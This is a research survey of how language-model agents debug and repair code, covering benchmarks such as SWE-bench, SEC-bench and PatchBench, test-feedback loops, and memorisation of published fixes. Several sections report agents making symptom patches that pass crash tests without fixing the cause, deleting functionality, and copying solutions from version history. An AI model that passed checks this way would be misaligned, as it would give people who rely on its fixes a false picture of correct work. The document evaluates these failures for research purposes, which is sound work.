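With GPT-OSS-120B, pairing a debugger run with a shell run succeeded on an average of 60.0% of the 500 issues, compared with 64.7% for two shell runs. With Nemotron, the figures were 60.3% and 62.7%. Giving one agent both tools didn't help either. Both models may have been trained far more on shells than on debuggers, which could have favoured the shell runs. Only 22 of the 500 fixes touch three or more files, so the result is weak evidence about bugs that spread across a project.

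Debuggers designed for people also work poorly for language models. Stepping forward one line takes a full call to the model and reveals very little. When Xiang and colleagues gave their agent Python's debugger, the agent tried to use it on 191 issues and gave up on 53% of those attempts. They then built an interface that returns a whole function call at once, with its arguments, each line that ran, the variables each line changed and the result. With this interface, the agent resolved 63.8% of issues, and the average cost fell from $1.62 to $1.28. Its patches covered the right functions 66.4% of the time, compared with 60.2% with the ordinary debugger, so part of the gain seems to come from better localisation. Xiang and colleagues expect the interface to help less with memory leaks and with bugs that depend on the timing of parallel tasks.

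Magnuson and colleagues describe two other projects whose results are consistent with this. Debug2Fix improved repair when a specialised agent operated the debugger, but not when the main agent did. In SWE-PDB, models rarely used the commands that inspect a running program until the researchers trained them to.

The newest models need less of this kind of help, at least on short programs. Earlier models correctly predicted the output of 3- to 13-line Python functions 46% to 81% of the time, and recent ones do so 93% to 98% of the time. In the puzzle experiment by Daxerer and colleagues, models found nearly every planted fault just by reading the code. The researchers also tested the models with scripts and a debugger, and told them to gather evidence before answering. On the rewritten programs, this raised GPT-6 Luna's accuracy by 2.1 percentage points and Qwen 3.8's by 1.3, while GPT-6.1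 Sol stayed at 99.9%. These gains are small, but they mean the two models made about 60% fewer errors. Token use (the amount of text the models processed) rose 15- to 27-fold.

When the tools were optional, Luna still gained 1.5 points and Qwen 1.3. The models opened the debugger in at most 6.2% of these runs. In the rest, they ran small scripts or answered directly. Most of the benefit therefore came from running the program, and stepping through it line by line added little.

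### Trying again after a failed test

The simplest form of the loop skips the debugger and returns the error message to the model. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested this on seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 421 short Python problems from two benchmarks. If a program failed its tests, the model received the problem, its own code and the error, and had up to four chances to repair it. The experiment by Wang-Lin and colleagues showed that repair without any test can break correct programs, but Arimbur's loop stopped as soon as a program passed its tests.

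Every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on one benchmark and by 16 to 30 on the other. Each model made 76% to 95% of its total improvement in the first two of four repair rounds. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement because the same tests provided the feedback and determined the score.

Models repaired errors more often when the error message revealed more about the cause. On the first benchmark, they repaired about 77% of errors caused by an undefined name, where the message contains the name, but only about 45% of failed assertions, where the program runs but returns a wrong result. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports the same pattern, with logical errors the hardest to fix. It also reports that reasoning models kept improving over the rounds, while others soon levelled off.

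A rising success rate doesn't prove that a model has understood the error, because some of the gain comes from having several tries. Arimbur compared the repair loop with five independent attempts that received no feedback at all:

| Model | Repair with feedback | Five fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% |
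| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% |

Compared with fresh attempts, feedback cut token use by up to half but barely changed how many problems the models eventually solved. The comparison isn't exact because the fresh attempts also used a higher temperature. Asking for a diagnosis seemed to help. Two rounds of repair gained Llama 3.3 70B 12.2 points when the prompt told it to work out the error's meaning and root cause before fixing it, compared with 6.7 when the prompt only asked for a fix. Some of that gap may be variation between runs.

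More rounds of repair help little once a model is stuck. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, followed GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 over ten attempts. The first attempt at repair produced 53% of the total gain. Of the programs that never recovered, about 38% remained the same wrong program across all ten attempts. Showing the model its full history of attempts raised that share to about 49% and didn't improve the recovery rate. A failing program was 36 times more likely to recover if another of the model's first attempts at the same problem had passed. Repair worked mainly on problems the model could already solve some of the time.

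### Noticing that something has failed

All these experiments start from a failure that somebody has already noticed. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, examined what happens when nobody is watching for failures. Agents wrote programs for five tasks: two arcade games, a survival game, the management of a simulated online service, and a daily report compiled from the data of several apps. They improved their programs over rounds of feedback. For some programs, the agents also had instructions to write checks on whatever the program relied on.

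The researchers then froze the programs, ran them without the agent and changed something in their environment. In the arcade game Seaquest, where a submarine picks up divers, one change made the divers swim away from the submarine. One program checked that touching a diver increased the number on board. The submarine never touched a diver again, so the check never produced a result, and the program kept running without rescuing anyone or raising an alarm.

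A program counted as failing if it kept less than half of its original performance. For every failure, the researchers recorded whether the checks had raised an alarm. In three of the tasks, they also called the agent back to repair the program, whether or not there had been an alarm. They didn't tell the agent what had changed, but it could run the program in the new conditions. The table covers programs written by Codex running on GPT-6.1 Sol. Its last column also includes programs without checks, and for Seaquest that column uses a second set of changes.

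| Task | Failures missed by the program's checks | Failures missed by a simple rule on results | Unreported failures repaired once the agent was called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 52% | 7% | 69 of 77 |
| Simulated service | 64% | 8% | 37 of 37 |
| Daily report | 89% | Not possible | 55 of 55 |

The simple rule raises an alarm when the program's success count falls below half its usual level. This rule can't be used for the daily report, because the program can't check whether its report is correct. "Repaired" means only that performance returned to at least half the original level, though the Seaquest programs averaged 81% after repair.

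The agent made equally good repairs whether it received a full report on the program's run, a one-bit alert that something was wrong, or no information at all. It could rerun the program and collect its own runtime evidence, so the supplied report added nothing. The result therefore doesn't show that such evidence is useless for repair.

Cao and colleagues compared the effects of poor noticing and poor fixing by replaying ten-day deployments in which the change came before day 4. On a scale where 1 is the value of an undisturbed program, failing Seaquest programs scored 0.35 when nobody called the repair agent, Codex, and 0.46 when their own checks called it. Using a monitor that had learned the normal range of many measurements from 20 ordinary runs raised the score to 0.81. Keeping the programs' own checks but replacing Codex with a perfect repairer added only 0.01 to the 0.46, so for Codex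 on these tasks, poor noticing clearly lost more value than poor fixing.

With Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B managing the simulated service, the same monitor raised the value only from 0.38 to about 0.46, because their repairs usually failed. The monitor also reacts to any change, so it raised false alarms for more than half of the changed programs that still worked.

Codex could write good checks when it knew what they were for. Cao and colleagues added a paragraph explaining that only a failed check would call the agent back. The share of failures that new programs missed then fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to zero for the daily report. The Seaquest programs now checked that rescues kept happening, which none had done before. Three open-weight models given the same explanation for the daily report still missed 84% to 100% of failures.

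These programs weren't faulty when the agents wrote them, and the changes in their surroundings were artificial. Three changes caused 102 of the 107 failures in the Seaquest repair test. The result also seems to conflict with the experience of open-source maintainers, who have more bug reports than they can fix. Unlike maintainers, who have to review and test repairs themselves, Codex could install its repair without review, and a score showed at once whether it had worked.

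### Failures in running services

When an online service fails, engineers usually work from logs and from metrics such as response times and error counts, and they may be unable to repeat the failure. The simulated service is easier to diagnose. Its program adds and removes servers to keep performance within set targets, and every failure showed up as a drop in the number of hours on target. Codex could also rerun the simulation while it worked on a repair, but engineers can't rerun an outage that depended on one day's traffic.

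Cao and colleagues tested what agents can learn from recordings alone, though with a game and the daily report rather than a service. Codex received unlabelled records of its own programs' past runs. It detected changed conditions in all 120 failing Seaquest episodes and all 24 failing days of the report, with no false alarms on unchanged runs. Qwen3.8-27B, Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B detected the change on 62%, 50% and 10% of their failing report days. These results show that agents can detect a change from records, but an engineer facing an outage would still need to know which component caused it.

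## Does a patch that passes the tests remove the cause?

Automated repair systems that predate language models typically made small changes to a program, ran the tests after each one and kept any change that passed. Qi and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches reported by three such systems and found that the overwhelming majority were incorrect and amounted to deleting functionality. For example, if a program crashes while reading an image's colour table and no test checks the colours, deleting the code that reads the table makes every test pass. In the same year, Smith and colleagues checked patches against tests that the repair systems had not used. For programs that already passed most of their tests, the systems were as likely to break one of these new tests as to fix one.

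Because of this work, researchers distinguish plausible patches, which pass the available tests, from correct ones. *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS Fuzz* reports that its agent generated plausible patches for 61% to 72% of a set of past vulnerabilities. That range does not measure how many of the patches were correct.

### How SWE-bench scores a fix

In SWE-bench, the agent receives the text of an issue and the project's code as it stood before the developers' fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that then decide the score, neither of which the agent sees:

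- tests that fail on the old code and pass once somebody has fixed the issue, taken from the developers' own change;
- tests that pass both before and after the developers' fix, which show whether a patch has broken something else.

A patch has to pass all the tests. The score will be too high if wrong patches pass, and too low if correct ones fail. Later checks found both problems.

*UTBoost* (2025) looked for wrong patches among the agents' patches that SWE-bench had accepted. It used GPT-4o to write additional tests, then compared the accepted patches with the developers' patches. Some of the accepted patches failed the new tests. The method covered only tasks with at least one accepted patch, which were 224 of the 300 in SWE-bench Lite and 81.6% of those in SWE-bench Verified.

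For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

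Many of those rejected patches may still have removed the fault. Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't resolve the issue or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A patch rejected only for poor quality can be a correct repair. Maintainers accepted only slightly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's rejected patches had only quality problems. The agents also had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can respond to a reviewer's comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

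### Tests that fail correct patches

OpenAI's audit found the opposite problem, tests that reject correct patches. It covered 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details of one particular implementation. For example, one issue is a request for the Python tool pylint to use type annotations when it draws diagrams of a program. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the task description. For example, a fix in the mathematics library SymPy resolved three separate issues, and its tests cover all three, but the task describes only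 one.

The flawed tasks come to about 82 of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had reached 80.9% when OpenAI published the audit. Some models had inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and OpenAI found signs that models had seen some of the original fixes in training. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

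METR's maintainers found far fewer correct patches that failed the tests. They reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. This doesn't refute OpenAI's figure, because the sample is small and comes from three projects, and because a patch that fails an unfair test can still be wrong.

### The successors to SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages. The best score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, and a separate review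 by software engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post about an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

The best model's score of 80.3% is higher than the share of sound tasks on either of OpenAI's counts, so the model must have passed some broken tasks. These make up at least 8% to 14% of the whole set, depending on the count. Weak tests explain part of this, because they let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Copying is another explanation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version history.

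Newer benchmarks use code that models can't have seen. *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes one that Specific Labs built from private code licensed from companies. The best result in September was 38.8%, by Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code. That is much lower than the scores on the older benchmarks, but Real-SWE has only ten tasks, and some involve work other than correcting faults, such as moving customers between systems.

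### A crash in one place and a fault in another

Security benchmarks often use a simpler check than SWE-bench does. They rerun the proof-of-concept input and accept the patch if the program no longer crashes. SEC-bench checks patches for 300 past vulnerabilities in C and C++ this way. In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench, and 97.3% of Codex's patches passed.

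One of the SEC-bench tasks shows how little such a pass can mean. It concerns mruby, a small implementation of the programming language Ruby. A compiler in mruby first translates a Ruby program into simple instructions, and a virtual machine then carries them out. The two have to agree on how to pass arguments, the values that a program hands to a function. If there are 14 or fewer, the compiler places them one after another in the virtual machine's storage slots, called registers. If there are 15 or more, it packs them into an array and puts the array in a single register. The crash comes about as follows:

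1. A Ruby program assigns a value to part of a string, using 13 ordinary arguments and a keyword argument. The keyword argument and the assigned value take up two more places, which makes 15 in all.
2. The compiler should therefore pack the arguments once there are 13 ordinary ones. It sets the limit to 13 at one point, but a later check uses 14, so it leaves the arguments unpacked.
3. The virtual machine counts 15 arguments and expects an array.
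4. It takes the first argument, which is an ordinary value, for the address of an array and reads memory that it shouldn't. AddressSanitizer stops the program and reports an error in the virtual machine.

The fault is the wrong number in the compiler. The compiler has finished by the time the program crashes, so none of its functions appear in the stack trace. The developers corrected the check in the compiler. The agent instead made the virtual machine check, at the point of the crash, that the first argument is an array.

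With that patch, the original input no longer crashes mruby, but the compiler still produces wrong instructions. Other routines in the virtual machine read arguments the same way without the agent's check, so a similar assignment to part of an array still reads the wrong memory. In the patched routine, if the first argument happens to be an array, it passes the check, and the virtual machine unpacks it as though it held the whole list of arguments. The program then continues with the wrong values instead of crashing. The patch has hidden an error that used to be obvious, as did the patch that made `mean` return 0 for an empty list.

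Shen and colleagues found signs that agents often work like this. Of the Codex patches on SEC-bench, 81% changed a function in the stack trace. In 92 tasks, the developers' fix was entirely outside those functions, yet 64% of the agent's patches changed one of them and still stopped the crash. This suggests that the agent often relied on the stack trace to choose where to edit, but it doesn't mean that 64% of the patches were wrong, because a patch near the crash can be a good one.

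They also measured how closely the agents' patches resembled the developers' own. Their score is

similarity = 0.3*T* + 0.3*K* + 0.2*S* + 0.2*D*

where *T* is the overlap between the changed lines, *K* is the same overlap with more weight on the language's keywords, *S* compares the structure of the surrounding code and *D* compares how data flows through it. The measure treats added and removed lines separately and ignores comments and the wording of messages. Above 0.75, the researchers counted a patch as probably memorised. On average, 25% of the patches by three agents were above that line, compared with 11% when the same models saw only the vulnerable code and could not explore the project.

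The researchers suspect that more context helps a model recall the historical fix. It might equally help it work out the right fix, since a missing range check can have one obvious correction. Still, the 25% is a reason to doubt that SEC-bench scores reflect debugging alone.

### How PatchBench tests a patch

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench so that neither guarding the crash site nor recalling an old fix would be enough. They started with reproducible past vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects and prepared the tasks in several steps:

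1. They kept only vulnerabilities whose fix lies outside the functions in the crash's stack trace.
2. They compared two sets of functions, those active when the program first reaches the code that the developers fixed (*F*ₚ) and those active when it crashes (*F*꜀). The overlap, |*F*ₚ ∩ *F*꜀| / |*F*ₚ ∪ *F*꜀|, had to be at most one half. If each set has four functions and they share two, the overlap is 2/6, and the task qualifies.
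3. They reversed the developers' fix to recreate the vulnerability in the newest version of the project where this still worked.
4. They rewrote the code around the fault without changing what it does, for instance by renaming variables and restructuring loops, so that the historical patch no longer fitted.
5. They checked each developers' fix by hand, removed unrelated changes and discarded tasks whose fix did not address the cause.

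The last step was necessary because some supposed fixes were themselves symptom patches. In the graphics library Skia, the commit recorded as the fix for a memory error only changed how the test program interpreted its input, so the error was still there even though the original input no longer triggered it.

This left 213 tasks from 32 projects, each with a hand-checked reference patch. Testing an agent's patch required many more inputs than the original one, so the researchers ran two fuzzers on each vulnerable program for ten minutes each. One started from the original input and followed the same path through the program before branching off. It found a median of 33 further crashing inputs per vulnerability, while the other, a conventional fuzzer, found four.

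The researchers then sorted the inputs by what happened in the vulnerable program and in the version with the reference patch. Inputs that crashed only the vulnerable program show whether a patch stops the whole family of crashes. Inputs that crashed neither version are harmless, and they show whether the program still works as intended. A patch solves the task only if

- no related crashing input triggers a memory error any more;
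- no harmless input triggers a new one;
- the program's output on harmless inputs, such as decoded values or generated files, matches the output with the reference patch;
- the program passes every project test that it passes with the reference patch.

The comparison uses the reference patch because the vulnerable program's output may be wrong. In mruby, for example, fixing the compiler changes the results of some calls that never crashed.

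### From 97% to 59%

The researchers tested 11 agents, including the three best systems from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. They gave each agent the whole project, the crash report, the original input and the commands to build and run the program, and told it to fix the underlying cause. The agents had no web access and, in most cases, a budget of $5 per task. The table shows six of the 11.

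| Agent | Stops the original crash | Stops all related crashes | Keeps intended behaviour | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis (competition system) | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
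| RoboDuck (competition system) | 46.5% | 39.9% | 51.6% | 29.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

Scoring the agents only on whether they stop the original crash would make them look 1.83 times as successful as they are. It would also rank GPT-5 above Gemini 3.5 Flash, because GPT-5 stopped far more of the original crashes, even though it solved slightly fewer tasks.

The percentages for Codex, the best agent, correspond to 207 patches that stopped the original crash, 126 of which solved the task. Of the other 81, 33 still allowed a related crash. The remaining 48 stopped every crash in the test but failed because the program misbehaved on harmless inputs or failed the project's own tests. Strengthening the crash test with more crashing inputs would therefore have caught fewer than half of these failures.

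Budget limits are a common objection to such studies, and 1Password acknowledges similar criticism of its own experiment in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*. To address this objection, Shen and colleagues raised the limit to $25 for three agents. Codex's score rose from 59.2% to 61.5% by $15 and then stopped improving, and the other two gained about as little. Sixty-seven of the tasks went unsolved by all 11 agents.

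The harness made a bigger difference. RoboDuck and another competition system, Buttercup, ran on the same GPT-5.6 Sol as Codex but solved only 29.6% and 42.7% of the tasks, respectively. RoboDuck lets the model end a run when it isn't confident. Buttercup produced no patch for 23.5% of the tasks because its search failed to find the relevant code. Shen and colleagues suggest that Atlantis did worse because some of its parts follow fixed procedures designed for weaker models. One of these procedures limits each patch to one function.

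### Four ways to stop a crash without fixing the program

Shen and colleagues read the patches that stopped the original crash but failed the other checks, and describe four patterns.

The most common type of failure was an incomplete check near the crash, which accounted for 41 of Codex's 81 failures and 47 of Claude Code's 87. In the chemistry library RDKit, for example, Codex enlarged a list just before the program would have written past its end. The patch did not remove the malformed values that caused the overflow, and with other inputs they reached other lists.

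In a second group, the agent changed code downstream of the fault, and the patched program stopped crashing but gave wrong results. The library Assimp reads 3D models, whose surfaces consist of small faces. Its loop skipped any invalid face without advancing a counter, which later led to an overflow. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the number and arrangement of faces in the result.

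Some agents deleted the code that crashed. This can be the right fix, for instance when a program releases the same memory twice and the patch removes the second release. But in nDPI, a library that analyses network traffic, Buttercup removed the whole block that extracts information about encrypted connections. The patch passed the crash test for the same reason that deletions passed the weak tests of 2015.

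The fourth pattern was a check so broad that it also rejected valid inputs. It was less common, because the agents' checks were usually too narrow.

Comparing outputs was important for catching these patches. Without that check, the average share of solved tasks would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. Eighteen Codex patches failed only the output comparison. The researchers read all 18 to see whether the check had rejected any good repairs, and none was correct.

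### What the PatchBench scores leave out

Codex's score of 59.2% is probably still slightly too high. Fuzzing can't reach every relevant path through a program, and when the researchers reviewed the accepted patches by hand, they found that 7.1% of Codex's and 6.8% of Atlantis's left part of the cause in place. Excluding those patches, about nine of Codex's 126, would reduce its score to around 55%.

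The score also applies only to vulnerabilities whose fix lies away from the crash, because Shen and colleagues excluded the others. An agent should do better on ordinary crashes, where the stack trace often leads to the fault. All the tasks are in C and C++, and agents might do better or worse in other languages.

Maintainers can't use the full procedure on a new bug, because it needs a correct patch for comparison. They could compare the outputs of the patched and vulnerable programs, but they would have to judge which differences are improvements. PatchBench is also public, so future models may train on it, though researchers can use the same method to create new tasks.

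### Patches from the AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge covered a broader set of bugs. Its finalists built systems that found and patched vulnerabilities without human help, and the 2025 final used 63 flaws that experts had planted in C and Java projects. The organisers aimed for variety rather than bugs that are hard to patch.

*SoK* (2026), a study of the competition, also ran two reference agents on the 63 flaws. Patches had to compile, stop the crash and pass functional tests, and experts then read those that passed. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced passing patches for 53 flaws, but 20 of these patches (37.7%) were wrong. A simpler agent produced 57 passing patches, of which 26 (45.6%) were wrong. The competing systems did better when they validated patches more thoroughly. About 16% of the patches that Atlantis submitted were wrong, as were about 21% of Buttercup's.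 Shen and colleagues quote a range of 16% to 38% from this study, in which the low end is the figure for Atlantis and the high end is the figure for Claude Code.

One team submitted no wrong patches. It ran a fuzzer on each patched program for about five minutes before submitting, but it also submitted relatively few patches, so its record may partly reflect which flaws it patched. Two other teams had 68% and 77% of their patches rejected. Most of those rejections came in bursts on one or two projects, which points to a flawed submission strategy more than to poor repairs throughout.

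In early 2026, Team Atlanta, which built Atlantis, tested newer agents on the same 63 crashes, comparing ten combinations of model and harness with up to three attempts per crash (*Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, 2026). The best combination correctly fixed about 45 crashes, compared with 33 for Claude Code a year earlier. But about 20% of the best combination's passing patches were still wrong, compared with about 40% for the weakest. Each combination ran only once because people had to read the patches.

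Team Atlanta sorted the 145 wrong patches by what was wrong with them. Some belong to more than one group.

| What was wrong | Patches |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 |
| Stopped the symptom and left the cause | 38 |
| Guarded the right place too weakly | 28 |
| Used an unsuitable function or data type | 15 |
| Chose the wrong kind of protection | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed about correctness | 4 |

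Symptom patches make up only about a quarter of the total. More often, the patch changed something that had been working. Such a patch can remove the cause of the crash and still not be a correct repair. For example, several agents correctly added a check for a null address but made the function return early when the check failed, which skipped work the function still needed to do.

Others failed because the agent didn't know which data to trust. In one task based on Wireshark, a program that inspects network traffic, the faulty code used a length stated in the incoming packet, which an attacker can set to anything. Many agents' patches still used that length.

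Team Atlanta also tried to filter out wrong patches without human reviewers. It collected the passing patches that several agents had written for the same crash and asked GPT-5.3 Codex to choose the one most likely to be correct. The model received no extra tests and no hint about which patches were wrong. On the crashes where at least one patch was wrong, its choices gave more correct repairs than the best single agent in almost every comparison and tied with it in the rest. Three candidates per crash worked best on average, and adding more raised the cost without reliably improving the result.

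## Does a correct patch show that the model understood the bug?

A model can produce a correct patch without diagnosing the bug. In the score-averaging program, a model that replaces `rows[1:]` with `rows` may have worked out that the file has no header and that the slice discards a score. But it may instead have ignored the faulty code and written a new program from the description "read a file of scores and average them". If the program and its fix were public, the model may have reproduced the fix from its training data. All three processes could produce the same code, and therefore the same test results.

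How a model arrived at a correct patch affects how well it may handle the next bug. Rewriting code gets harder as a program grows, especially if nobody has a full description of what the program should do, and recall doesn't help when nobody has published a fix. Each method leaves some evidence, but none of it is conclusive.

| How the model got the patch | What one would expect to see | Why this can mislead |
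|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | A small edit at the fault and true statements about why the program fails | The stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the patch |
| Rewriting | Many changed lines that the fix did not need | A model may understand the bug and tidy the code as well |
| Recall | A patch that matches the published fix, and worse results on new or reworded code | Simple bugs often have one obvious fix, and rewording can confuse a model that never saw the fix |

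### Counting the edits that a fix needed

Zhu, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, measured how much of a program models change when they repair it. To know which edits were necessary, the researchers planted the bugs themselves:

1. They took correct Python programs from two public collections of programming tasks.
2. A language model added, deleted or replaced one line. The researchers kept the result only if the program then failed its tests.
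3. They combined up to four of these bugs in one program, at least three lines apart. The spacing was meant to keep the bugs independent, so that fixing one would not change what the others needed.
4. They discarded programs that at least seven of nine models repaired perfectly, which left 5,751.

The benchmark then checks each bug separately. It takes a version of the program in which every other bug has its known fix, applies only the model's edits for the remaining bug, and runs the tests. If the tests pass, the model has fixed that bug. For a program with *k* bugs,

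precision = (*f*₁*n*₁ + … + *f*ₖ*n*ₖ) / *N*

recall = (*f*₁ + … + *f*ₖ) / *k*

where *f*ᵢ is 1 if the model fixed bug *i* and 0 if it did not, *n*ᵢ is the number of lines in the known fix for that bug, and *N* is the number of lines the model changed.

Suppose a program has two one-line bugs and a model changes ten lines. Two changes fix the bugs, and the other eight don't affect what the program does. The program passes every test and recall is 2/2, or 100%, but precision is 2/10, or 20%. The published scores are slightly more lenient. If the model's fix for a bug needs up to two more lines than the known fix, those lines also count as necessary.

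The prompt told all nine models to change as little as possible. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Programs that passed all tests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.0% | 45.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 39.7% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 71.8% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

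GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did equally well at debugging when judged only by tests, but most of GPT-5.1-Codex's edits were unnecessary, while most of Claude's were needed.

GPT-5.1-Codex's recall is oddly low, since a program that passes all its tests should have no planted bugs left. This is largely because of how recall is measured. The benchmark moves the model's fix for each bug into the original program, where it may not work if the model has restructured the code. Recall therefore understates how many bugs are fixed by models that rewrite a lot. Zhu and colleagues read a sample of passing programs with imperfect recall and found that 70% were correct but had been restructured in this way.

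Test feedback didn't make the edits more precise. Zhu and colleagues let models revise their edits up to three times on 500 of the programs. In one version, the models also saw the tests and error messages. More programs passed, but precision mostly stayed the same or fell. The coding agent Claude Code, which could also see test results, reached only about 50% precision.

### Poor diagnosis or a habit of style?

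Low precision may mean that a model could not tell which line was wrong, so it changed every line that might be. It may also mean that the model found the line and then cleaned up other code, as some programmers do.

The best evidence that models over-edit out of habit is the large effect of the prompt's wording. Without the request for minimal edits, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points, and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell below 20%. That request contains no information about where the bug is, so much of the over-editing seems to depend on how the model interprets the task.

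Style doesn't explain all of the unnecessary edits. The researchers also read failed repairs in which some of the edits were right. In 39.2% of these, the model had fixed every planted bug but failed the tests because it had introduced a new one. A model that understood the program would have left that code alone or changed it safely. However, in 1.9% of the over-edited programs that passed, precision was low because the model had fixed a bug in the supposedly correct solution.

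Asking a model to name the faulty line tests more directly whether it can find the bug. In the puzzle experiment by Daxerer and colleagues, recent models named the line almost every time on short programs. These models are newer than those in the table, so the two results don't conflict. Low precision is a good reason not to treat a passing program as evidence of diagnosis, but it doesn't prove that the model failed to diagnose the bug.

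A model that had seen the published solution could also be rewriting the program from memory. To test this, Zhu and colleagues had models reword the correct solutions before inserting bugs. Precision rose by only about three percentage points, so memorisation probably explains little of the over-editing.

### Recalling a published fix

Memorisation is a bigger worry for benchmarks built from real projects, because the code, bug report and fix have often been public for years. Researchers have studied the problem most closely on Defects4J, a collection of more than 800 bugs from Java projects, first released in 2014.

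Older models were clearly trained on some of Defects4J. About 79% of GPT-3.5's correct patches for its bugs were identical to the developers' fixes. That alone is weak evidence, because a one-line bug may have only one natural fix. The stronger evidence is that GPT-3.5 usually still produced the original fix after the faulty code had changed so much that this fix should no longer have been correct.

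Another method measures how familiar the code looks to a model. For each fragment of text, a model assigns a probability to what comes next, and the negative log-likelihood is

NLL = −log *p*(next fragment | everything before it).

A fragment scores about 0.1 if the model gave it a 90% probability, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a 1% probability. Unusually low scores across a whole file suggest that the file was in the model's training data. Using this and similar measures, *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024) found strong signs that the model codegen-multi had memorised Defects4J, but only limited signs for Llama 3.1.

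In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) combined this measure with a test on rewritten code. They renamed variables and restructured code without changing its behaviour, then asked seven models to repair both versions. On Defects4J, success fell by 4.1% for GPT-4o and by up to 15.98% for Llama 3.1, and it tended to fall more where the original code had looked more familiar. The effect was smaller on GitBug-Java, a collection of bugs from 2023.

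A drop in performance after rewording doesn't by itself prove that a model was recalling a published fix. Haroon and colleagues planted their own faults, so there was no published fix to recall. Rewording still made models miss many faults they had found before. Llama 3.1 had the largest drop in De Koning and colleagues' test despite showing limited signs of memorisation in the earlier study, which may be because a small model is easy to confuse.

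### How much recall raises current scores

Current models have memorised some fixes. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the developers' fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen.

Researchers disagree about how much this raises scores overall. *BenchChecker* (2026) removed the bugs it judged contaminated and recalculated the scores of the top ten systems on SWE-bench Verified. On bugs that should take a person one to four hours, every system lost more than a fifth of its success rate, so a score of 50% would fall below 40%. On easier bugs, the loss was less than a tenth. Recall may matter more on harder bugs, but the removed bugs could also have been easier for some other reason.

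*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested memorisation directly, with a more reassuring result. It gave models the first 40% of a block of changed code from a reference patch and asked them to continue it. Claude Fable 5 reproduced 15.1% of these blocks almost word for word, but it did the same for 14.5% of other code from the same projects that was older than its training cutoff, so it had no special memory of the benchmark's solutions. For the models with enough memorised projects to compare, success on those projects was not measurably higher than on the rest.

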